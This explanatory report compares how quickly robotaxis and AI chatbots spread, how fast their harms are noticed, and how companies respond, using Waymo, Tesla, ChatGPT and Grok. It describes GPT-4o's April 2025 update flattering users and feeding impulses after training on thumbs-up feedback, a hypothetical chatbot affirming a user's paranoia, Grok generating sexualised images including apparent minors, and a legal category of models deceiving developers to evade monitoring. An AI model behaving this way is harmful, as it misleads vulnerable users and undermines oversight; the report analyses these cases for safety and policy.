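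A new model can also lead people to use a product more. In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Alphabet reported "significantly higher engagement per user" in the Gemini app, especially since the launch of Gemini 3. Exposure to Gemini 3 grew both because it took over existing conversations and because people had more of them.

### Software updates for robotaxis

Updating the software across a robotaxi fleet is closely equivalent to replacing an AI model. A robotaxi's driver is mostly software, so a company can change the driver of every car overnight. The fleet still drives about as many miles as before, but all of them now depend on the new version. Waymo's cars drove an average of about 360,000 miles a day in California in the third quarter of 2026, so a fault in an update to all of them could affect that many miles on the first day in California alone.

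This is a real step increase, although a count of cars or rides would not show it. It involves far fewer uses than ChatGPT's, but a single driving error can kill someone. A company can also make the step smaller by updating a few cars first.

Changes that involve hardware arrive more slowly. In 2026 Waymo began carrying public riders in a new vehicle, the Ojai, the first to use its sixth-generation driving system. Pichai expected the Ojai to carry more riders over the following months. The new system can reach the public in the Ojai only as fast as Waymo puts the cars on the road.

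Waymo has also changed what its existing cars are allowed to do. In the summer of 2026, for example, it resumed freeway driving. Its weekly rides in California were 24% higher in September than the average for July and August. That is a large jump for a robotaxi service, but part of it was a recovery from a weak summer, and Hubbard's data don't show how much came from freeway driving.

The area in which robotaxis operate can grow more suddenly than the number of rides. In mid-August 2026, Waymo received permission to expand across much of California. The area in its filings with the state regulator grew from 1,796 census tracts (small districts used for population statistics) to 6,298, although Waymo said it would open the new territory gradually. The nearly 250 square miles that Lambert reported in October opened within a week. People there could meet robotaxis on streets that had had none,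 and the cars had to handle roads where they had not carried passengers before. But until Waymo adds vehicles, the same fleet has to cover the larger area.

A software change can increase the total use of robotaxis only to a limited extent. An update to Waymo's 4,000 cars might make them somewhat busier, but each car can still carry only one party at a time and has to drive to the next one. ChatGPT's image generator, by contrast, led people to make 700 million pictures in a week, on top of their other use of the chatbot.

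## Why the two speeds differ

Waymo's 4,000 cars provide about 500,000 paid rides a week, or roughly 125 each. To provide another million rides a week, the company would need about 8,000 more cars, places to park and charge them, and people to look after them. ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour in March 2025, and they used it on phones and computers they already had.

### Why AI products spread quickly

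ChatGPT was free at launch and ran in a web browser, so someone who heard about it could start using it within a minute. A robotaxi passenger pays for each ride and must be in a city where the cars operate. OpenAI did not have to survey a city's streets before people there could use ChatGPT, and no regulator had to approve the launch.

Users also advertise AI products by sharing what they make with them. Anyone who saw a friend's picture in the Studio Ghibli style could immediately try to make one. A video of a driverless car may spread just as widely, but most people who watch it can't order a ride.

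A company that already has hundreds of millions of users can spread a new feature without finding new customers, as Google did when it put AI Mode inside its search engine.

Computing capacity is the main physical limit on how fast AI products reach users. Every answer takes time on a chip, and new data centres are slow to build. But a chip can serve people in many countries, and a company can switch it from one product to another without moving it. When capacity runs short, the company can give each user less, as OpenAI did when it limited image generation. Each robotaxi trip takes a whole car, so when cars run short, passengers wait longer.

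### What a robotaxi service needs

Waymo buys electric cars from other manufacturers and fits them with sensors and computers at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. Introducing a new model can take years. Waymo and the Chinese carmaker Zeekr announced their partnership in 2021, and their minivan, the Ojai, was due to carry its first public riders in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). The Ojai has over 40% fewer sensors than the previous vehicle, which should make it cheaper. EVwire reports that Waymo is working towards making tens of thousands of vehicles a year at Mesa. AZ AI Agenda described an earlier plan to assemble just over 2,000 Jaguars there, adding to about 1,500 already in the fleet.

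Each car needs a depot and a charger nearby. Stumpf points out that Waymo also needs people to vacuum the cars and plug them in, and remote staff to help when cars cause a traffic jam. In California, Waymo's cars need remote help about four times per hundred rides. At that rate, 500,000 rides a week across the whole fleet would require 20,000 interventions, and five times as many rides would require 100,000 unless the software improved.

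Before opening in a city, Waymo maps the streets and tests its cars on them. In Denver, its cars began collecting 3D data in September 2025, some with an employee in the driver's seat and some with nobody on board, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Public rides began a year later.

The law can add much longer delays. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In February 2026, Waymo had a permit to test in New York City with a human operator, but no rules existed for a driverless service. Waymo doesn't expect its first riders in Toronto until 2028.

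A robotaxi company has to pay for all this before its rides earn any money. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in early 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion that autumn, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). If Waymo spent the whole loan on the 16,000 cars it wants to add by the end of 2027, it would have about $310,000 for each. It also has to pay for depots and staff, but money is probably not the tightest limit at the moment.

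### California's permits

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where its driverless cars may use public roads. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers in them and charge fares. Each agency issues separate permits for testing and for full service, so a company has to pass through several stages. In November 2022, for example, the Commission let Waymo carry passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, but not charge them (Roth, 2022).

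The Commission's reviews of paid driverless service have varied greatly in length. The dates below come from *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the Commission's letter approving Waymo's latest expansion.

| Area | Waymo applied | Commission approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
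| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and nearby areas | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| San Diego, Sacramento and much of the rest of the Bay Area and greater Los Angeles | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The commissioners had to vote on Waymo's first application, while staff could approve the later ones. Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, waited about seven months for its first approval, which came in June 2022, according to the California Public Utilities Commission.

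The 2026 review was much longer than the previous two. It covered a new vehicle and a far larger area, and San Diego's public transport agency objected. The agency feared that stalled robotaxis would block its buses and trolleys, and argued that local governments should have a say. Staff replied that the Commission had already settled the question of local control and that the DMV was responsible for road safety, but they asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about protecting riders during major disruptions.

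Waymo caused some of the delay itself. It applied to the Commission within nine days of the DMV's approval in 2024 and 2025, but took more than two months in the latest case.

### San Diego from mapping to open service

Waymo's cars were mapping San Diego neighbourhoods such as Little Italy and Hillcrest in 2025, according to SanDiegoVille (2025). On 21 November the DMV approved driverless service in the city. Waymo said at the time that it would carry its first riders there in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

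On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless operation in San Diego, with only employees as passengers at first (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). The Commission gave its approval five weeks later. Waymo invited its first public riders on 1 September, when it had a few dozen cars in the city and a service area of 50 square miles (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). On 14 October it opened the service to anyone with the app (Waymo, later entry in *From the road*, 2026).

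The employee stage lasted less than eight weeks, and the invited stage lasted six weeks. In Phoenix, Waymo took about three years to go from its first rides for volunteers in 2017 to opening its driverless service to the public in 2020.

Waymo employees were taking driverless rides in San Francisco by March 2022 (Hawkins, *Waymo says fully driverless rides are coming to San Francisco*). Waymo got permission to charge the public about 17 months later. In San Diego the same interval was under six weeks, mainly because Waymo had applied long before the employee rides began. It could also rely on years of driverless service elsewhere.

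The Commission's long review probably delayed Waymo's San Diego opening by a couple of months at most. Waymo had planned to open in mid-2026 anyway, and in early July it had not yet begun driverless operation there, more than seven months after the DMV approved it.

Some cities have opened more slowly. Waymo invited its first riders in San Antonio in February 2026 but did not open the service to everyone until October, nearly eight months later. It already had permission to carry the public there, so the wait must have had another cause. When the service began, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) said the company would invite people gradually "to ensure a seamless experience", which sounds more like concern about waiting times than about crashes.

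Even a short invitation-only stage can provide useful evidence. If Waymo had 50 cars in San Diego and each gave 125 rides a week, they would have completed about 38,000 rides in six weeks. A fault that harmed someone once in every 10,000 rides would probably have shown up about four times, but a fault ten times rarer could easily have gone unseen.

### Was the slowness a choice?

Waymo chose to go slowly in its early years. When it began charging passengers around Phoenix in 2018, it had cars and customers, but at first it kept an employee behind the wheel. That made each ride more expensive and limited how far the service could grow. Waymo accepted both drawbacks while its system was not ready to drive unsupervised.

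Waymo also says its driving system goes through a formal safety review before deployment, and it has published the criteria. This is evidence that safety concerns can delay a release. But the criteria don't show how often the system has failed the review or how long Waymo then waited, so we can't tell from them how much of Waymo's slow growth came from caution.

California's permits are also a deliberate choice, made by the state instead of the company. Requiring a test stage before full service gives regulators a chance to see problems while few people are exposed. The DMV's rules also require each company to have a safety case, a detailed account of how it tests safety (The Mercury News, 2026). But some of the time a company spends waiting for a permit doesn't make its cars safer. The DMV had dealt with road safety in San Diego nine months before the Commission finished its review, and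 the objections about taxi drivers' jobs were not about how well the cars drove.

The best evidence that hardware slows robotaxi fleets is the five years between the Zeekr announcement and the Ojai's first public rides. By the summer of 2026, though, Waymo had more finished Ojais than it was using. In August, a hobbyist counted 684 from the air that were ready to deploy at the Mesa plant, according to Electrek's *Waymo has nearly 1,000 robotaxis waiting at its Arizona factory*. Only about 300 were in commercial service around that time, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). California was probably not short of cars either, since Hubbard's data show that Waymo's mileage there rose in the third quarter while rides fell slightly.

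The August approval allowed paid driverless rides in 18 counties, on city streets and freeways, by day and night, so permission was not the main limit by then either. Waymo said it would expand gradually under its safety framework. Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) noted that depots, charging, mapping and remote support would all have to be in place first. Waymo's decision to open in San Diego with a few dozen cars could reflect caution, a shortage of chargers and staff, or both. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

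Deliberate caution slowed robotaxis most clearly in Phoenix before 2020. Since then, law and vehicle supply have also slowed growth, and running the cars in each city now seems to limit growth more than building them does. These causes affect safety differently. A shortage of chargers slows the growth of exposure only until the company installs more, whether or not it has learned enough by then. A safety review can stop an expansion even when the company has everything else it needs.

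### Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars

Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars, which DiMauro reported in October 2026, would require the fleet to double about every six months until the end of 2027. ChatGPT's weekly users were recently doubling about every 20 months, so Waymo would be growing much faster in proportional terms. Waymo added about 1,000 cars between December 2025 and October 2026, or roughly 23 a week, and would have to add about 260 a week to reach 20,000.

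The reported target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 is an early test of Waymo's schedule. Waymo would have to double its fleet in ten weeks to meet the target. If it ended the year with 5,000 cars, it would have to double the fleet every six months throughout 2027 to get back on schedule.

Several older obstacles have shrunk now that Waymo has the money, a cheaper vehicle and permission to operate across much of California. Stumpf reports that Hyundai has said it plans to make tens of thousands of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo. But in July 2026 Waymo was only beginning to test that car's self-driving system, with a specialist on board, and California's August approval covered only the Jaguar and the Ojai. So most of the cars Waymo adds in the next few months will probably be Ojais.

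Even if the plan succeeds, robotaxis will still give far fewer rides than ChatGPT handles messages. At 125 rides per car a week, 20,000 robotaxis would provide 2.5 million weekly rides. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, which would be 7,200 messages for each ride, down from 36,000.

### Tesla's software route

Tesla could avoid the slowest part of Waymo's expansion because it has already sold many of the cars it hopes to use. Their owners can buy a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while a human watches the road. If Tesla made the system safe enough to drive alone, it could make existing cars driverless with a software update. The number of driverless cars could then jump suddenly, in the kind of increase that ChatGPT's image generator produced.

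As of early December 2026, Tesla had not introduced driverless operation in customers' cars. Its terms still required drivers to watch the road in late November, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026). On 21 October, the company had set a new target of the second quarter of 2027. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been promising buyers driverless operation since 2016, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026).

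The new target is also narrower than the original promise. Owners would add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only in areas where the fleet already operates. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that the first would be Model Ys with version 15 of the software, but that Tesla had not explained the insurance or how much owners would earn.

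In October those areas were parts of six metropolitan regions, mostly small zones with low-speed routes. In one of the six, the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars still had human drivers, so this report does not count them as robotaxis. A software update alone would not let Tesla remove the drivers, because the company also lacks the state permits for driverless service.

For now, Tesla's driverless fleet is growing mostly through new cars, as Waymo's is. The Cybercab joined the service in Austin in September 2026. On 17 November, Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs in Texas, bringing its driverless vehicles on the state register to 1,507, against Waymo's 1,321 (IT之家, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026). Registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers, however. By the end of the month, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, but riders had seen only 518 of them (Hale,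 *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026).

Tesla's mileage has risen quickly from a low base. Its total driverless miles grew from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), and to nearly two million by late October. Waymo was still driving about seven times as many miles a week, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

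On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether these included miles with a human supervisor. They probably did, since driverless miles alone would have had to grow fivefold in six weeks to reach that total.

Customers' cars could change this pattern if Tesla meets its 2027 target. If 16,000 owners joined on the first day, Tesla would add as many robotaxis that day as Waymo plans to add in 14 months. But Tesla would still control who joined and where the cars drove, so it could admit a few hundred cars at a time instead.

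## How long it takes to notice a harm

The detection lag starts with the first harm. Someone then has to recognise it as a harm, someone has to link it to the product, and the news has to reach a person who can change or stop the product. The lag is therefore the sum of three delays:

detection lag = time to recognise the harm + time to link it to the product + time to reach someone who can act

After a robotaxi crash, the first two delays are usually short. With a chatbot, either can last for months.

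### A crash and a conversation

If a robotaxi knocks down a cyclist, the harm happens at a known moment, and the cyclist and any witnesses recognise it at once. They can also see which car was involved. The car's sensors record the collision, and the company can usually receive the data remotely. According to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, some manufacturers have detailed data "almost immediately after a crash". Staff who can pause the car, or the whole fleet, may know about the crash within minutes.

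The first information about a robotaxi crash may be incomplete. The data may show that an airbag opened but not whether anyone was hurt, and a cyclist who feels fine at the scene may discover a fracture the next day. One crash also doesn't prove that the software has a fault that will hurt other people. Engineers have to reconstruct what happened, and sometimes they need a second, similar crash to be sure. The regulator also depends on the company to report honestly. Cruise's first report to NHTSA about a crash in San Francisco in October 2023 left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

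Now suppose a man spends six weeks telling a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot keeps agreeing. The harm is hard to trace to any one message. The man is unlikely to recognise it, because he believes the answers. The company has the text from the first night, but nobody there recognises it as evidence of harm. His sister notices that he has stopped sleeping, but she may blame his job, and his doctor may not think to ask about chatbots. Someone can connect his condition to the chatbot only after learning about the conversations, and then has to tell the company, where a complaint to customer support may take weeks to reach anyone who works on the model.

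People can also disagree about whether an AI product caused a harm, even long after the facts are known. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* mentions a family who allege that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what would have happened without it.

### Crash reports and safety data

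NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company has five calendar days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. It must report less serious crashes, such as those with more than $1,000 of damage, by the 15th of the month after it learns of them, so a company that learns of one on 1 July has until 15 August.

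The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines notice broadly. A news story or a customer's complaint counts even if the company has not checked it, so investigating first does not extend the deadline.

Companies used to have one day to report crashes that involved a death, a hospital visit or a pedestrian, and now have five. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* says the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about especially serious crashes. The agency kept the five-day limit after public comments in 2026. The extra days probably matter little unless a company is unwilling to act on its own data and the regulator has to step in.

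NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of automated-driving crashes a year and publishes the data monthly. But companies do not have to tell it how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, so a rise in reports could mean that the cars have become more dangerous or that there are more of them.

California's quarterly data include miles driven, but they arrive later. Hubbard analysed the figures for July to September 2026 on 25 November, eight weeks after the quarter ended. A collision on 1 July would have appeared in that analysis nearly five months later. The quarter's collision rate was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters published in the current format, although complaints rose.

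Waymo's own safety analyses take even longer to appear. On 24 September 2026, Waymo published results for more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, 86 days earlier. It estimated that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures help people judge the service as a whole, but a total covering so many miles is a poor way to spot a new fault. If a software update had doubled the rate of injury crashes during the last 10 million miles, the overall rate would have risen by less than 4%.

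A robotaxi can also do harm without hitting anything, for example by blocking an ambulance. The order does not require companies to report such incidents, although NHTSA can investigate them. In July 2026 the agency's head said companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Someone has to collect reports of several incidents before a pattern becomes clear. The same is true of robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses, which federal regulators were still investigating in November, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

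### Incident reporting for AI

The main American laws on AI incidents are aimed at disasters. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the large amount of computing used to train them. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

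- Someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

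A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. The listed kinds include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

None of this clearly covers a wrong dose of medicine or the man who believed his neighbours were spying on him. Even if a chatbot harmed thousands of people in these ways, one at a time, the developer would probably not have to report it under SB 53. By contrast, a robotaxi company must report a crash within five days if it sends even one person to hospital.

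New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The 72 hours can start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This is closer to NHTSA's idea of notice than California's rule is, because California counts from discovery. But New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, so its shorter deadline will do little about everyday harms. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

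The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident can be a single death that an AI system led to directly or indirectly. A chatbot's part in a suicide could therefore qualify, but someone would first have to connect the death to the chatbot. The Act itself sets no limit in days for reporting incidents with these models.

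The public will learn little from the American reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. Outside researchers will therefore not be able to track AI incidents the way Hubbard tracks Waymo's collisions.

### ChatGPT users in distress

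Slow harms are the hardest to detect because often no single event prompts anyone to report them. The best-known figures on users at risk come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI estimated that in a given week:

- 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy and little sleep).
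- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated from the percentages that 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania every week. Some people belong to more than one group. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At July 2025 volume, that would be about nine million messages a week.

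To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation, reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts and measured how often such conversations occurred in ChatGPT's traffic. Because these conversations are rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimates. If 7 in every 10,000 users are in a psychotic or manic state, a detector that catches 6 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users would flag about 16 people, 10 of them by mistake. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it gives no error rates. It also warns that the estimates may change substantially.

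ChatGPT had been public for nearly three years when OpenAI published these figures. Windows Central knew of no earlier data of this kind from an AI company of that size (*OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*). OpenAI must have known about the problem sooner, because it already tested its models for how they handled suicide and self-harm. In September 2025 it also said it was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its "thinking" models (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). But it didn't announce until October that emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide would join its standard safety tests for new models.

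The October tests suggest that OpenAI could have found some of the problems earlier. The previous version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard for a good response in only 27% of more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, compared with 92% for the new version. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so ChatGPT failed much less often in ordinary use. This kind of test doesn't require millions of users, so OpenAI could run it before a release once it knew what to look for.

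The weekly percentages are rates among people who use ChatGPT, and they don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal or psychotic. Some of them may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and ChatGPT may help some of them. Researchers would need to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time, to measure how much harm it causes. OpenAI estimated that its update had made responses that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less common, but did not say how common they had been in everyday use.

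### Does a larger service notice problems sooner?

Fast growth exposes more people, but it also produces evidence faster. AI companies have logs of nearly all the conversations on their own services, and a fault that would appear once a year on a small service may appear every day on ChatGPT. A simple model shows how much difference this makes:

days to detect = reports needed ÷ (uses per day × probability of harm × share of harms reported) + days before a harm becomes apparent

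ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025. Suppose that one message in 10 million does harm, that people report one harm in 100, and that the company needs ten reports to recognise the fault. If the harm is apparent immediately, the ten reports will arrive in about four days. On a service a hundredth of the size, they would take more than a year. On either service, about 1,000 harms would occur before the company recognised the fault.

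Searching the logs can reduce the number of harms that occur before a company notices. If software could recognise half of the harmful messages without waiting for complaints, it would find ten in about two hours, after only 20 harms. This is the best argument that AI companies can cope with rapid growth, and it applies beyond chatbots.

Waymo's large fleet also helps it notice harm sooner. Its September figures imply about 185 injury-causing crashes in 270 million miles, or one every 1.5 million miles. If that rate holds in California, Waymo's cars would have about seven such crashes there every four weeks, given the distance they drove in the third quarter of 2026. If a software update doubled the rate, they would have about 14. At the old rate, 14 or more crashes would occur in only about 1% of four-week periods, so Waymo would have good reason to suspect a fault within a month. A fleet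 a tenth of the size would need about nine months to collect the same evidence.

For chatbots, the argument is strongest when a harm is frequent and visible in the text. In April 2025, for example, users noticed within days that an update had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. Anyone could see the problem in a single answer, and millions of people were getting such answers.

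Having more users helps much less with noticing delayed harms. If people take six weeks to show signs of dependence, adding users doesn't shorten the delay, and more people become dependent in the meantime.

Other harms happen outside the conversation. Someone who follows bad medical advice may fall ill a week later and never tell the chatbot, so the conversation looks ordinary in the log. The victim of a fraud may never have used the chatbot that wrote the fraudulent message. The company could search all its logs without learning that either person had been harmed.

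Software can also miss harms that are in the text. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because the program that checks it, called a classifier, rated the content as less serious than it was. OpenAI was still working on how to respond when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. A program that checked each conversation separately might classify each one as harmless.

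A company can search only the conversations it has. According to NHTSA, the maker of a driver-assistance system may never learn about a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner contacts the company. AI developers have the same problem with models that people download and run on their own computers, because those conversations never reach the developers' servers.

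## How long it takes to stop a harm

The response lag, from the moment someone able to act knows about a harm until the harmful use stops, has three parts:

response lag = time to decide + time to prepare a fix + time to put it into effect

A company can skip the middle part by switching the product off or rolling it back to an earlier version that works. Either takes hours or days, because chatbots and robotaxis both run on software that the company can change remotely, but deciding to do it can take much longer. The records of two chatbot failures and two robotaxi failures are good enough to date the first harm, the first warning, the decision and the effective stop.

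### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people, agree with their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and is much more detailed.

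The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers using several "reward signals" and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

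Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

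The trial was a poor test for flattery, because people tend to like it. A larger trial that measured the same thing would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

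The response lag was therefore about two days, though partial relief came within hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If each sent as many messages as users did that July, ChatGPT handled about 1.9 billion messages a day, or more than 7 billion between the end of the release and the end of the rollback. Some of those messages went to other models, and flattery would have done little harm in most of the rest. But if one message in a million encouraged someone to do something seriously harmful, that would be about 7,000 in four days.

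OpenAI could have avoided this by listening to its expert testers. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour and personality problems, even when its metrics are good, and to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who found ChatGPT oddly enthusiastic that weekend had not been told that the model had changed.

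### Grok's image editing

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owns the social network X. Anyone could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph that someone else had posted, and the account would publish the result. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing images. Soon afterward, people complained that Grok was being used to undress women and children in photographs, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026).

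The harm began before the largest surge in images. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics sampled 20,000 images that Grok's account made between 25 December and 1 January, and about half showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

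One of the two main estimates of how many of the images were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days starting on 29 December. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. It also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

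The sample is so large that chance could change the three million figure by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it relies on so few images, but if chance were the only source of error, it would still be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The Center's definition of sexualised affects both figures more than chance does. It included people in underwear or swimwear, and AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that the Center did not say how many images were made without the subject's consent. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves.

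Conger and colleagues at the New York Times reached a lower figure. They analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January, using one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images were sexual images of women, which gives at least 1.8 million over nine days. This estimate leaves out men and covers a slightly shorter period, so it is compatible with the higher one.

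A third count is of the same order of magnitude. The researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). That is about 160,000 a day, compared with an average of 200,000 in the newspaper's estimate.

#### From the first warnings to the block

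xAI had clear warnings by Friday 2 January. Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok put people in bikinis. French ministers reported X to prosecutors that day, and the Indian government gave the company 72 hours to explain what it was doing. Grok's account posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was urgent, although a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what the company had decided.

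The first restriction came about six days later, when X limited the account's image generation to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while Nolan reports that Grok announced it on Friday 9 January. The number of images fell sharply. If Grok had been making sexualised images at a steady rate, it made 1.2 million to 1.6 million of them, more than half the total, after the warnings of 2 January gave the company reason to act and before the restriction.

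The restriction left paying users free to continue. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and was a victim, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already paid and verified. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

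The measures largely worked on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But people could still use Grok's separate app and website, where AI Forensics found that Grok would make images far more explicit than those it made on X, including full nudity.

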